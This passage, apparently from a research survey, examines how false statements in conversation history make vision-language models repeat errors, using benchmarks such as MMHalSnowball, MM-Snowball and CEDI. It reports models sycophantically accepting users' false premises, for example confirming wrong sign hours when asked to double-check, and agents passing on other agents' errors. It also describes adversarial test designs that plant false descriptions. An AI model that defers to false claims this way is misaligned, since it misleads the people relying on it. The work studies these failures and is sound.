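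The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Increasing the spread brought little or no benefit in the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the text. However, Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and four of the six models had only about 20 responses each.

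In a second experiment, Chakrabarti changed only the words between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second unsupported claims. This result is less convincing because every response in the comparison group was selected for having an unsupported second claim. In the table, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim is supported half the time even after an unsupported one. Drawing that model's next claim again, without changing any words before it, might therefore have avoided as many errors as the intervention, which prevented 33% to 39%.

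Both experiments leave the false claim in the text. They show that the model can avoid later errors despite the claim, but not how many later errors the claim caused. Measuring that would require removing or replacing the claim and letting the model continue. The paper mentions a "prefix-swap", which may be such a comparison, but reports no result from it.

No known study has run an equivalent test with image input, starting from errors the model makes by itself and following the rest of the answer. Lee and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the role of exposure bias in vision-language hallucination remains unclear. Vision-language models also condition on their own text, so a similar effect is plausible. But Chakrabarti's models answered from memory, with nothing in the input to contradict a false claim, and the paper does not cover dialogue or answers based on a supplied source. An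 image could limit the damage by contradicting a false claim, but that may not be enough, since the text-only models of Zhang and colleagues invented flights even with the full list in the input.

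## Planting a false description before a question

Zhong and colleagues built a dialogue test called MMHalSnowball, in which the image and the question stay the same and only the earlier text changes. They put a false description of the image into the conversation as if the model had written it, then asked a question that the description answers wrongly. Because they choose the falsehood, they know what to look for in the reply and can use the same one with every model. The drawback is that the model did not make the error itself.

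Zhong and colleagues present their study as the first investigation of the effect in vision-language models, but at least one closely related paper appeared a few months earlier. *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning* (2024) includes a test called EvalDial. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs*, EvalDial uses adversarial dialogue to measure how much text biases a model's answers.

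### Writing the description

Each item starts with a question and answer from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and short descriptions of regions of the same photograph. In one example, the question is "What is the animal to the right of the dog?" and the answer is "sheep". ChatGPT combines these into a statement that the animal to the right of the dog is a sheep. It then replaces "sheep" with a false answer, "cow". The false answer must be at most two words long, incompatible with the true answer and visually very different from it.

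The researchers make the same change in the region descriptions, so the sheep becomes a cow there too. ChatGPT then uses the altered material to write a fluent description of the whole photograph in fewer than 100 words. It has to include the false statement and write like an assistant that can see the photograph. In the finished conversation, the user asks for a detailed description, the assistant answers with the false text, and the user asks the original question. In the main version of the test, the user also asks for a single word or phrase in reply.

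The test covers four types of hallucination.

| Type | What is false in the description | Example: true answer, then planted answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | One visible object becomes another | Bed, chair | 1,128 |
| Attribute | A property such as colour or size | Shallow water, deep water | 1,208 |
| Relation | A position or an interaction | Girl at the bottom of the image, girl at the top | 1,318 |
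| Imagination | An added object that is not in the image | No dog, a dog | 1,319 |

The answer's wording determines the first three types. Nouns are classed as existence, adjectives and verbs as attribute, and answers from a fixed list as relation. For imagination, ChatGPT names an object that is absent from the photograph's labels but would suit the scene. The question is always "Is there a … in the image?" and the right answer is always "No".

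ChatGPT also checked the results, and the researchers kept an item only if ChatGPT judged that the description contradicted the true answer and supported the planted one. This left 4,973 items. Three people then reviewed 400 of these, 100 of each type, and found that the planted answer conflicted with the true one in at least 99% of cases and that the description supported the planted answer in 95% to 99%. The reviewers answered questions about the texts, so their review would not catch a photograph that GQA had labelled wrongly.

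### Flip rates, worked through for one model

A fall in accuracy mixes questions on which the false description changed the answer with questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Zhong and colleagues therefore also look only at the questions that a model answers correctly in a clean context, meaning the image and the question alone:

flip rate = (right in a clean context, and the planted answer after the false description) ÷ (right in a clean context)

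weak flip rate = (right in a clean context, and no longer right after the false description) ÷ (right in a clean context)

The weak flip rate also counts refusals and other wrong answers, such as "goat". The printed formulas divide by the model's accuracy, but the reported percentages make sense only as shares of the questions the model answered correctly.

The researchers compared the clean context with three kinds of planted history. One was the false description. Another was a true description, which ChatGPT wrote from the unaltered material. The third was an irrelevant exchange, in which the user asks whether the image contains visual elements and the assistant replies with general remarks about lines, shapes and colours. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with seven billion parameters, gave these results:

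| What comes before the question | Accuracy | Flip rate | Weak flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean context) | 71.24% | | |
| True description | 89.28% | 4.74% | 6.35% |
| Irrelevant exchange | 65.35% | 14.93% | 21.06% |
| False description | 14.96% | 78.21% | 81.29% |

The clean accuracy corresponds to about 3,543 correct answers. After the false description, the model gave the planted answer to about 2,771 of these questions, gave some other wrong answer to about 109, and still answered about 663 correctly. It also correctly answered about 81 questions that it had got wrong in the clean context.

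After the irrelevant exchange, about 529 of the 3,543 answers changed to the falsehood that the researchers had prepared for the other condition, although it appeared nowhere in the conversation. Many questions have only two plausible answers, such as yes and no or left and right, so a model that changes its answer often gives the planted one. The models' word choice was also partly random, so some answers would have changed even if Zhong and colleagues had only asked the question again.

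The flip rate of 78.21% therefore overstates the effect of the false description. Subtracting the 14.93% flip rate measured with the irrelevant exchange leaves about 63 percentage points, which is the closest this experiment comes to measuring how much the false statement raises the error rate. The false description lowers accuracy by 56 points compared with the clean context, 50 compared with the irrelevant exchange and 74 compared with the true description. The last figure is the least useful measure of harm because the true description contains the answer to the question.

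### How far the irrelevant exchange rules out length

Zhong and colleagues conclude that snowballing, rather than the length of the context, explains the drop. The evidence is good for text of this length. The one irrelevant reply they print is about 130 words long, compared with about 95 for the false description of the same photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped six points with the irrelevant text and 56 with the false description.

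The test is narrow, however, because it uses a single question and answer, and the reply could apply to any picture. A 20-turn conversation about the photograph's contents might weaken the image's influence even though 130 words about art do not. Jiang and colleagues built MM-Snowball to study errors over longer dialogues.

MMHalSnowball also has no condition where the false statement is about something the user doesn't ask about, so it cannot show whether a false statement about a bench would mislead a model about the phone.

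### Differences between models

Zhong and colleagues tested 12 open models with language components of about seven billion parameters, larger versions of three of them, and GPT-4V. The table shows a selection. The figures for the true description and the irrelevant exchange come from the paper's appendix, because two rows of the corresponding table in the main text don't match the models' clean scores.

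| Model | Clean context | After true description | After irrelevant exchange | After false description | Flip rate, irrelevant exchange | Flip rate, false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 75.17% | 93.20% | 74.68% | 2.63% | 2.09% | 93.07% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 59.88% | 86.10% | 54.90% | 4.54% | 17.90% | 90.36% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 60.47% | 88.06% | 59.82% | 7.82% | 18.99% | 86.63% |
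| MiniGPT-4 | 37.12% | 67.67% | 35.11% | 5.75% | 23.62% | 84.18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.24% | 89.28% | 65.35% | 14.96% | 14.93% | 78.21% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.94% | 91.27% | 77.12% | 20.03% | 2.81% | 71.70% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.12% | 75.39% | 56.46% | 21.40% | 20.75% | 66.11% |
| GPT-4V | 60.49% | | | 52.00% | | 23.30% |

MiniGPT-4 was not robust, even though its accuracy dropped the least among the open models, by 31 points. It answered only 37% of the questions correctly to begin with, and 84% of those answers flipped. CogVLM's accuracy hardly changed after the irrelevant exchange, yet it had the highest flip rate of all the models, which shows that ignoring irrelevant text and resisting false text are separate abilities.

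Larger language models did not clearly help. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 had the same flip rate as the smaller one, and the larger ShareGPT4V had a slightly higher rate (80.01% against 77.18%). Only InstructBLIP improved, from 90.36% to 76.15%. The larger versions only double the size of the language component, so these results are weak evidence of how a much larger model would behave.

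GPT-4V's accuracy fell by only 8.5 points, but the drop is hard to interpret because the model refused to answer in about 12% of cases in the clean context, which lowered its starting accuracy. The flip rate excludes those questions, and by that measure the false description still misled GPT-4V on nearly a quarter of the questions it could answer.

GPT-4V sometimes corrected the planted text openly. One false description said that two elephants were beside the horses in a photograph and that an elephant was wearing a blanket. GPT-4V apologised for its "previous description", as if it had written the planted text, but answered from the image that there were two horses and one of them was wearing the blanket.

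### Which falsehoods spread most easily

The flip rate also depends on what the description gets wrong.

| Type | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | 98.79% | 98.70% | 10.01% |
| Existence | 79.30% | 77.68% | 21.83% |
| Attribute | 78.85% | 86.23% | 21.87% |
| Relation | 57.07% | 94.62% | 45.78% |

After the false description, open models almost always agreed that an imagined object was present. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly denied that such objects were present 82% of the time in a clean context and 1% of the time after the false description. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' tendency to answer "Yes". That tendency also existed in the clean context, so it can't be the whole cause, but it may make a false "Yes" easier to trigger. A photograph also gives less direct evidence that a dog is absent than that a girl is standing at the bottom.

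The model may then add to the falsehood. One planted description of a tennis player ended by saying that a dog added to the atmosphere. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether there was a dog, without the instruction to be brief, it answered that there was one "standing by the blue tarp on the chain-link fence". The planted description mentioned the tarp and the fence but did not say where the dog was.

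Zhong and colleagues report that false relations spread less easily than the other types. This holds for LLaVA-1.5 and several other models, but InstructBLIP-7B and GPT-4V flipped more often on relations than on existence or attributes. Much of the variation follows from how well a model answers relation questions in a clean context, and models that answer them well are usually harder to mislead. Of the 12 smaller open models, five answered more than 78% correctly, and four of those had flip rates of about 57% or lower. The exception was CogVLM, with 82% correct and a flip rate of 93%. The other seven models answered fewer than 57% correctly, and their flip rates ranged from 60% to 95%. One would expect this pattern if a false sentence has more influence when the visual evidence is weak.

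### The models' own errors

Before MMHalSnowball, Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot study in which they asked three models about errors in the models' own descriptions. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked separately. Within the conversation, GPT-4V repeated its earlier error on 59.1% of these questions, LLaVA-1.5 on 74.5% and mPLUG-Owl2 on 73%. The samples were probably small, because the percentages would fit samples of 44, 51 and 37 questions, respectively.

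LLaVA-1.5's flip rate is close to the 78.21% in the planted version, while GPT-4V's is more than twice the 23.30% in the planted version. One possible reason is that ChatGPT picked planted answers that would look very different from the truth, while a model's own errors tend to suit the scene and contradict the image only weakly. If so, tests with planted text understate how easily a strong model misleads itself.

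The difference could also come from hard images. The pilot used questions about details that the model had already got wrong once, and it had no irrelevant exchange for comparison. Suppose a model can answer such a question correctly only half the time, even with no earlier text. If one correct answer is enough to keep the question, the model would get about half of the kept questions wrong on a second attempt in a clean context. Some of those wrong answers would repeat the original error without any influence from the conversation. The pilot therefore shows that models often repeat their own mistakes on questions they can answer, but not how many of the repetitions the earlier text caused.

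### Scoring by matching words

MMHalSnowball counts a reply as correct if it contains the expected answer, and as flipped if it contains the planted one. GPT-4V's correction about the blanket contains both "horse" and "elephant", so it could count as both correct and flipped. A model that writes "sofa" when the expected answer is "couch" gets no credit.

Asking for a single word or phrase reduces these problems, but it also changes the results. GPT-4V's flip rate rose from 14.26% without the instruction to 23.30% with it, while its weak flip rate fell from 43.95% to 27.69%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's flip rate changed less, and was 79.96% without the instruction. The scoring rule makes GPT-4V's figures less certain, but it probably does not explain the much larger effect in the open models.

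### Whether trusting the description is a mistake

Before the question in this test, the conversation contains a request to describe the photograph and a fluent, detailed description. Using that description to answer the question is often sensible. A true description raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 18 points. If most descriptions in practice are accurate, a model that follows them will usually do better than one that ignores them, even though it will fail badly on a test where the relevant detail is always false.

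This argument is stronger for text from a reliable outside source than for the model's own text. The model's own description comes from the same reading of the image, so it adds little independent evidence, and repeating it preserves any errors in that reading. But the model cannot tell from the conversation whether a description was planted or its own. MMHalSnowball also never presents the same false description as the user's words. The flip rate may therefore measure the model's reliance on text in general more than any particular reliance on its own text.

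Some replies openly rely on the planted text. For a photograph of a horse in shallow water, the planted description called the water deep. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that it couldn't determine the depth precisely from the image, "but it is described as deep", and inferred that the water was at least several feet deep. Without the planted description, it had correctly called the water shallow.

Telling the models to use the image did not help. When Zhong and colleagues added the sentence "Please answer the question based on the given image", accuracy after the false description fell slightly for all three models tested, for example from 14.96% to 13.41% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers suggest that the models follow complex instructions poorly, and they turned to residual visual decoding, a method that adjusts the output probabilities directly. The result makes it less likely that the models simply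 misunderstood which source to use, though a model that follows instructions better might respond differently.

Planted text is probably easier to copy than a natural error because it has to include a sentence that answers the coming question, sometimes in almost the same words. In one example, the photograph showed a bed, but the description said that "the furniture shown in this photograph is a chair, made out of brass". When the user then asked "What type of furniture is shown in this photograph?", LLaVA-1.5-7B repeated the sentence about the brass chair almost word for word. In an ordinary conversation, a follow-up question would rarely match an earlier error so closely.

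### Five-turn dialogues and newer models

VisDiaHalBench, which Cao, Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, spreads the misleading text over several turns. Its five-turn dialogues are based on photographs and edited versions of them, and later questions refer back to things mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues used 5,000 of these dialogues with the original photographs and had the model answer the last question with no history, with true earlier answers, or with false ones. Li and colleagues also repeated MMHalSnowball for three of the older models and got nearly the same results as Zhong and colleagues. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, scored 71.00% in a clean context, 88.74% after a true description and 14.72% after a false one.

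The table shows the VisDiaHalBench results with ordinary decoding.

| Model | No history | True history | False history | Drop from no history to false history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.16% | 86.38% | 30.72% | 46.44 points |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 70.90% | 86.10% | 31.14% | 39.76 points |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 79.04% | 84.82% | 23.18% | 55.86 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.76% | 87.50% | 38.18% | 31.58 points |
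| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.58% | 87.66% | 36.38% | 39.20 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.52% | 79.20% | 65.20% | 8.32 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.86% | 88.44% | 54.62% | 26.24 points |

Some models released after 2023 also show the effect. InternVL3.5-8B, from 2025, lost about as many points as mPLUG-Owl2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was much more robust, but its successor Qwen3-VL-8B lost three times as many points, so robustness did not improve with every generation. All three are small open models, and neither set of results includes a large proprietary model more recent than GPT-4V.

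A model's ability to use a true history does not predict how badly a false one will mislead it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B each gained just under six points from true earlier answers, but false ones lowered their scores by 8 and 56 points, respectively. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model that uses the conversation without accepting everything in it.

Li and colleagues did not include an irrelevant history, but the true histories partly serve as that control. They have as many turns as the false ones and improved every model's accuracy, so the extra turns alone can't explain the losses from false histories. The drop for LLaVA-1.5-7B was smaller than on MMHalSnowball (46 points against 56), but this doesn't show that a longer false history does less harm, because the content also differs. Li and colleagues note that a false history here may contain useful questions and some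 true answers, while each MMHalSnowball description is built around one falsehood.

The scores without a history may also be too low a baseline. If the last question refers to an object from an earlier turn, removing the dialogue removes information the model needs. Li and colleagues' decoding method reduces attention to earlier answers that the image doesn't support. With this method, three of the four newer models scored higher with a false history than with none, which Li and colleagues attribute to useful information in the earlier turns. If so, the drops in the table understate the harm that the false answers do, since the same histories also help the models understand the question.

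## Longer conversations, planted and model-written

A user who believes a false statement about an image may return to it several times in one conversation. Jiang and colleagues built MM-Snowball, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, to follow a falsehood through such a conversation. The two-turn test of Zhong and colleagues could not do this. MM-Snowball has 4,992 six-turn dialogues, all about unedited images.

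To make a dialogue, the researchers had a language model break an image's content into simple facts about objects, attributes and relations. They then replaced one fact with a plausible falsehood, such as changing a cheetah to a leopard or red to orange. Each turn has a simulated user's question, a correct answer and a false answer that fits the falsehood.

### Six turns around one falsehood

Every turn has a fixed role. The examples in this table are invented and refer to the photograph of a woman on the phone. There is no bench in that photograph.

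| Turn | What the question does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about something basic, such as an object or a count | What is the woman holding? |
| 2 | Asks for finer detail, such as an attribute or a position | Which hand is the phone in? |
| 3 | Takes for granted something the image doesn't show | Why is the bench wet? |
| 4 | Refers back to the falsehood with a pronoun | What is it made of? |
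| 5 | Asks for an inference from the falsehood | Since it is wet, has it been raining? |
| 6 | Tells the model to look at the image again | Look closely at the image again. Is there a bench? |

Jiang and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,000 of the dialogues. GPT-5 compared each reply with the correct answer and marked it right or wrong. Its marks had a correlation above 0.85 with those of three human experts. GPT-5 was also one of the tested models, but Seed-1.6 outscored it at every turn from the third on, and Kimi K2.5 did so at turns 3, 4 and 5, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own replies.

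The researchers define two metrics. The visual fading ratio is the share of its turn-1 accuracy that a model has lost by turn 5:

visual fading ratio = (accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 5) ÷ accuracy at turn 1

LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61.35% at turn 1 to 0.50% at turn 5, or ten correct answers in 2,000. Its ratio, the drop divided by its turn 1 accuracy, is (61.35 − 0.50) ÷ 61.35 = 99.19%. A model that does equally well at both turns has a ratio of zero.

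The snowballing resistance score is the share of dialogues in which a model answers turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Visual fading ratio | Snowballing resistance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35% | 1.70% | 0.50% | 33.10% | 99.19% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95% | 56.95% | 9.35% | 69.35% | 84.40% | 4.15% |
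| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25% | 50.95% | 10.60% | 74.40% | 82.97% | 3.25% |
| GPT-5 | 67.95% | 46.70% | 49.35% | 77.80% | 27.37% | 23.25% |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.60% | 69.25% | 62.55% | 78.25% | 4.65% | 41.70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05% | 61.25% | 65.15% | 76.35% | −0.15% | 36.95% |

The six models' scores are within eight points of one another at turn 1 but almost 65 points apart at turn 5. Of all eleven models, GPT-5, Seed-1.6 and Kimi K2.5 scored at least 49% at turn 5, and the other eight scored no more than 18%. A model's turn-1 score doesn't predict which group it falls into. GLM-4.6V, an open model with 106 billion parameters, had the best score at turn 1 (68.25%) but dropped to 10.35% at turn 5. A model that rejects the false premise once can also still do badly later. Qwen3-VL-32B rejected it almost as often as Kimi K2.5 at turn 3, but then lost nearly 48 points by turn 5, while Kimi K2.5 gained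 four.

Errors also cluster within dialogues. Seed-1.6 got 69.25%, 63.95% and 62.55% of the answers right at turns 3, 4 and 5. If its answers were independent, it would get all three right in 27.7% of dialogues, but it did so in 41.7%. GPT-5 got all three right in 23.25% of dialogues, about twice the rate expected under independence. Snowballing would cause this clustering, but so would a mixture of easy and hard dialogues, as with the easy and hard images in the captioning example.

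### Is the image suppressed?

Most models lose accuracy between turns 3 and 5 and recover at turn 6. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the conversation suppresses the visual evidence without destroying it, and that models can use it again when the user directs them to it. Later text can't change the stored visual tokens, so in that sense the evidence could hardly be lost. It is unclear how much the conversation's text kept the models from using those tokens, and MM-Snowball's design makes that hard to measure.

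The questions differ from turn to turn, and those at turn 2 are about finer details, which are harder to see. All eleven models were 19 to 30 points less accurate at turn 2 than at turn 1, and Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that even a short history interferes with the use of the image. But Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6, which each lost about 28 points at turn 2, gained most or all of them back at turn 3, even though the history was longer and the question contained a falsehood. Harder questions at turn 2 explain this better than interference from the history.

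The same problem affects turn 6. Nine of the eleven models scored higher there than at turn 1, which came before any falsehood had entered the conversation. If the only change at turn 6 were that the image regained its influence, accuracy should return towards its turn 1 level without passing it. So the final questions are probably easier than the opening ones, or the instruction to look again itself helps. The instruction may even hint at the answer, because a user who asks for a second look usually suspects a mistake. A model that backs down whenever it is challenged would then be right at turn 6 without making better use of the image.

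The falsehood also comes from the user, who states it at turn 3 and builds on it at turn 5. A model could fail "Since it is wet, has it been raining?" even if this were the first question. Accepting a user's false premise is a weakness, but the model's own earlier text doesn't cause it.

Jiang and colleagues checked whether the position of the false premise matters by removing turn 1 or turn 2 at random and running the remaining five turns. The fall and recovery moved earlier in the conversation, and the visual fading ratio stayed about the same, although the paper gives no figures. This rules out an effect specific to the third turn. However, the remaining questions kept their order and content, so the questions themselves could still have caused the pattern.

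Their formal definition of snowballing has a similar weakness. It requires only that the expected size of the error grow from one turn to the next. A series of questions that get harder would meet that condition even if the model forgot each answer immediately.

A better test would ask a model the same turn-5 question alone, after a true history and after the false one. It could also give the instruction to look again before a question with no misleading history. Jiang and colleagues report none of these comparisons. Their correction method, conflict-aware visual rectification, blends the model's ordinary prediction with one made from the image and the current question alone. It raised turn-5 accuracy by less than half a point in both models they tried. This suggests that the models were often wrong at turn 5 even without the history, unless the blend gave the second prediction very little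 weight.

### Scripted answers or the model's own

The interpretation also depends on which answers were in the conversation history when a model reached turn 5. The benchmark contains a false answer for every turn, but Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they planted these as the model's earlier replies, as Zhong and colleagues did with their descriptions, or let each model continue from its own replies. They also include no condition in which the earlier answers are true.

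Qwen3-VL-32B correctly rejected the false premise at turn 3 in 56.95% of dialogues, but was right at all of turns 3, 4 and 5 in only 4.15%. So it stayed right through the next two turns in about 7% of the dialogues in which it had rejected the premise. How to interpret this drop depends on whether the history was planted. If it was, a scripted false answer replaced the model's correct rejection, and the later errors would resemble the flips on MMHalSnowball, with a user who keeps repeating the falsehood.

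If the history was the model's own, its correct rejection was still in the context when it answered turns 4 and 5. It would have written that there was no bench and then, two turns later, based an answer on the bench being wet. The model's earlier text would then have been true and the user's text would have misled it, which is almost the opposite of snowballing.

*MultiVerse* (2025), a test of multi-turn conversations about images, compares how vision-language models perform when the history contains reference answers and when it contains their own earlier answers. Models did markedly better with the reference answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the largest drop without them, 44.64%.

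Some of that drop may come from errors in the model's own history, but the model can also learn from the reference answers what a good answer looks like. The paper credits this kind of learning, suggesting that weaker models pick up the style and phrasing of the reference text. The score depends partly on how closely an answer matches a reference answer, so copying the style could help a model even if none of its own answers were false. As with the true descriptions in MMHalSnowball, comparing with a perfect history overstates the harm from an imperfect one.

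*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) addresses the length problem in text-only models. These models often do worse when a task arrives in pieces over several turns than when it arrives all at once, and the study tests whether their own earlier replies contribute. It intervenes on those replies, leaves the rest of the interaction in place, and controls for the shorter context that results from removing text. The replies affected the outcome beyond the effect of shortening the context. Their effect varied by turn and wasn't confined to one point in the conversation. The design would be easy to apply to images, where it would separate the effect of a model's own words from that of a longer context, but not the effect of its false words from that of its true ones.

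### Conversations the tested model helps to write

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, describe a test called CEDI in which the tested model's own replies form the conversation history. The examiner, GPT-4o, works from a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. It invents a user with a goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for the restroom in a restaurant. At each turn, the examiner picks an object and asks about it, taking the earlier answers into account.

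The examiner asks four types of question. Regular questions are about things in the image. Follow-up questions return to something the model has already said. Adversarial questions are about whether a plausible but absent object is there. Unanswerable questions assume that an absent object is there, like turn 3 of MM-Snowball. In one example, the examiner asks what a man is using to eat a cake when there is no man in the image.

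To test the effect of conversation history, Li and colleagues ran five open models twice, once with the conversation so far and once with each question in isolation. The models were InternVL2-8B, InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each turn, they measured the share of mentioned objects that match nothing in the image's annotations.

When the model could read the conversation history, this hallucination rate began near 26%, rose to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation, and then stayed around 30%. Without the history, the rate stayed between 21% and 25% after the opening turns, so the history adds roughly five to ten points. Both runs presumably began at a similar rate, because no history exists at the opening question. If so, part of the gap comes from the rate falling when the model answers later questions in isolation, and the rest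 comes from the rate rising when it can read the conversation.

This effect is much smaller than that of planted histories. A false history lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 46 points on VisDiaHalBench and 56 on MMHalSnowball. The measures differ, but so do the histories, because a model's own answers are mostly true. An average over whole conversations can hide a strong effect of the false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an earlier false answer raises the error rate by 40 points on three in ten questions, while true answers lower it by 7 points on the other seven. The average effect is 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 7, or about 7 points. CEDI's result fits that pattern, but it also fits a small, uniform effect of having any history at all.

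The rate levels off after the first third. If each error made the next one more likely without limit, it should keep climbing as false statements accumulate. Li and colleagues suggest that attention to the image weakens as the dialogue gets longer, but a steady weakening should also produce a steady rise. The models may instead settle early on a set of claims about the image and then repeat them.

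Other results support the same conclusion. With access to the history, models mentioned a smaller share of the objects in the image (5.7 points less), which Li and colleagues attribute to models repeating and elaborating earlier claims instead of describing new things. The per-turn measure counts a false object each time it appears, so an imaginary chair mentioned in eight turns raises the rate eight times. These repetitions count as snowballing if the model would otherwise have dropped the chair, but they are a milder form than building new falsehoods on the old one.

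A second measure, graph edit distance, avoids some of this double counting. It turns the whole conversation into one scene graph and adds up the changes needed to make it match the true one. The distance rose by 31.7 when models could read the history. But it also penalises objects that the model fails to mention, and models that could read the history mentioned fewer objects, so the increase doesn't come from false statements alone.

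Removing the history also removes the user's earlier questions, including any false premises, and can remove what a follow-up question refers to, as on VisDiaHalBench. A model that can't tell what the question refers to may give a vague answer that names few objects, which would lower its hallucination rate. A cleaner comparison would keep the user's turns and change only the model's answers.

### The same claims, asked separately

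Another comparison in CEDI comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversation. Li and colleagues turned the claims in each model's replies into yes/no questions, kept those that the image's annotations could settle, and asked the same model each question separately. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 58.36% of the claims in conversation and 66.90% when asked separately. InternVL3-8B's accuracy rose from 58.49% to 61.65%, and GPT-4o's differed by less than a percentage point.

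For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the error rate on these claims was 41.6% in conversation and 33.1% when the model answered separately, so about four-fifths of the errors would remain without the conversation. For InternVL3-8B, more than nine-tenths would remain. Yes/no questions are also easier, so the history may not account for all of the other errors. These are averages over all claims, and one early error may still make a few conversations go badly wrong. But they suggest that, in conversations like these, the models make more errors by misreading the image than by relying on their own earlier text.

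Longer conversation doesn't raise the error rate by itself either. Li and colleagues had people mark the errors in captions, in CEDI conversations, and in conversations with a simpler examiner that only imitates examples.

| Model | Caption | Simpler examiner | CEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15.0% | 6.4% | 26.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.3% | 16.6% | 38.3% |

The figures are the share of the model's sentences that contain a hallucination. Both models hallucinated in a smaller share of their sentences in conversations with the simpler examiner than in captions, even though the conversations were several times as long. The kind of question seems to matter more than the number of turns.

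### Question types and model size

Regular, follow-up and adversarial questions produced most of the turns with hallucinations in CEDI. Unanswerable questions were less common but had the highest hallucination rate per turn. Questions that call for a refusal generally led to more errors, particularly when the model could read its earlier replies. This supports the suspicion about MM-Snowball that a question with a false premise is difficult in itself and that the conversation history makes it harder.

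False premises do not account for all the errors. Li and colleagues removed the adversarial and unanswerable questions and retested three of the models. An automatic judge's hallucination score, MMHal, fell from 39.4 to 34.0, which was still above the score for captions (30.0). The share of mentioned objects that are not in the image rose slightly, from 22.2% to 24.3%. Ordinary questions and follow-ups are enough to bring out many of the errors. In MM-Snowball, however, every dialogue depends on a false premise from the user.

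Human annotators classed 62% of the errors in CEDI conversations as hallucinated objects, 20% as wrong attributes and 15% as wrong relations. Wrong attributes often came up in follow-up turns, where models changed an answer that had been right. In one conversation, the examiner gave the hours on a parking sign as 7 am to 7 pm and asked the model to double-check. The sign read 8 am to 2 pm, but Qwen3-VL-8B confirmed the examiner's version. Self-conditioning would have pulled the models towards their earlier correct answers, so in these cases the user's latest message had more influence than the model's own text. A model that gives way so readily would also appear to recover at turn 6 of MM-Snowball, when the user suggests looking again.

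Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. Li and colleagues compared sizes within three model families on 200 images. The InternVL2.5 models, from 1 to 26 billion parameters, and the two LLaVA-1.5 models hallucinated about equally at every size, or slightly less at larger sizes. Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated substantially more at larger sizes, peaking at 32 billion parameters on several measures. Larger models may describe more and so have more chances to be wrong.

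These comparisons measure overall hallucination. Li and colleagues don't compare runs with and without history for each model size, so it isn't clear whether larger models are more or less sensitive to their own errors. Results from MM-Snowball suggest that larger models may have a small advantage. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was less accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version at turn 1 (43.10% against 51.30%) but more accurate at turn 5 (6.55% against 3.15%). The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model was also more accurate at turn 5 than the 8-billion one (9.35% against 5.05%). All four models still lost more than 80% of their initial accuracy by turn 5.

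Training against hallucination in single answers didn't carry over well to conversations. Li and colleagues tested four mitigation methods in CEDI conversations, and only RLAIF-V consistently reduced hallucination. The other three did about as well as the original models or worse. One of them was SENTINEL, Peng and colleagues' method of training against the first false object in a caption. If such first errors were the main source of hallucination in conversations, SENTINEL should have helped more. Conversations also contain types of error that its training didn't cover, such as accepting a false premise.

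Most of CEDI's experiments use open models from 2023 to 2025. GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, appears only in the overall ranking, where it had a higher (worse) graph edit distance than the older GPT-4o on all three image collections (80.62 against 60.53 on MSCOCO, for example). The distance rises with both invented and missing content, but GPT-5.4 mini mentioned slightly more of the objects in the images than GPT-4o did, so its worse score can't be due to omitted objects.

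*When History Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) extends the comparison to models that also process audio. Questions that models answered easily in isolation became substantially harder within a conversation. The paper's test, ReTurn, separates the benefit of earlier turns from the interference they cause. Models sometimes recovered the relevant part of the history but failed to apply it, or answered from the wrong source. These failures can occur without an earlier false statement, because a question can become harder when it might refer to several images, recordings or answers. A lower score in conversation is therefore not enough to show snowballing, even in recent models.

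### One model's error in another model's input

The misleading text can also come from another model. In a multi-agent system, several models work on a task in turn, and each one receives what the previous one wrote. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a visual error can spread from agent to agent. One agent misreads the image and puts the error in its message. The message reduces a detailed image to a few sentences, so it keeps the false claim but omits much that would contradict it. The next agent also has the image, but it tends to treat the message as strong evidence and pass the claim on in its own words.

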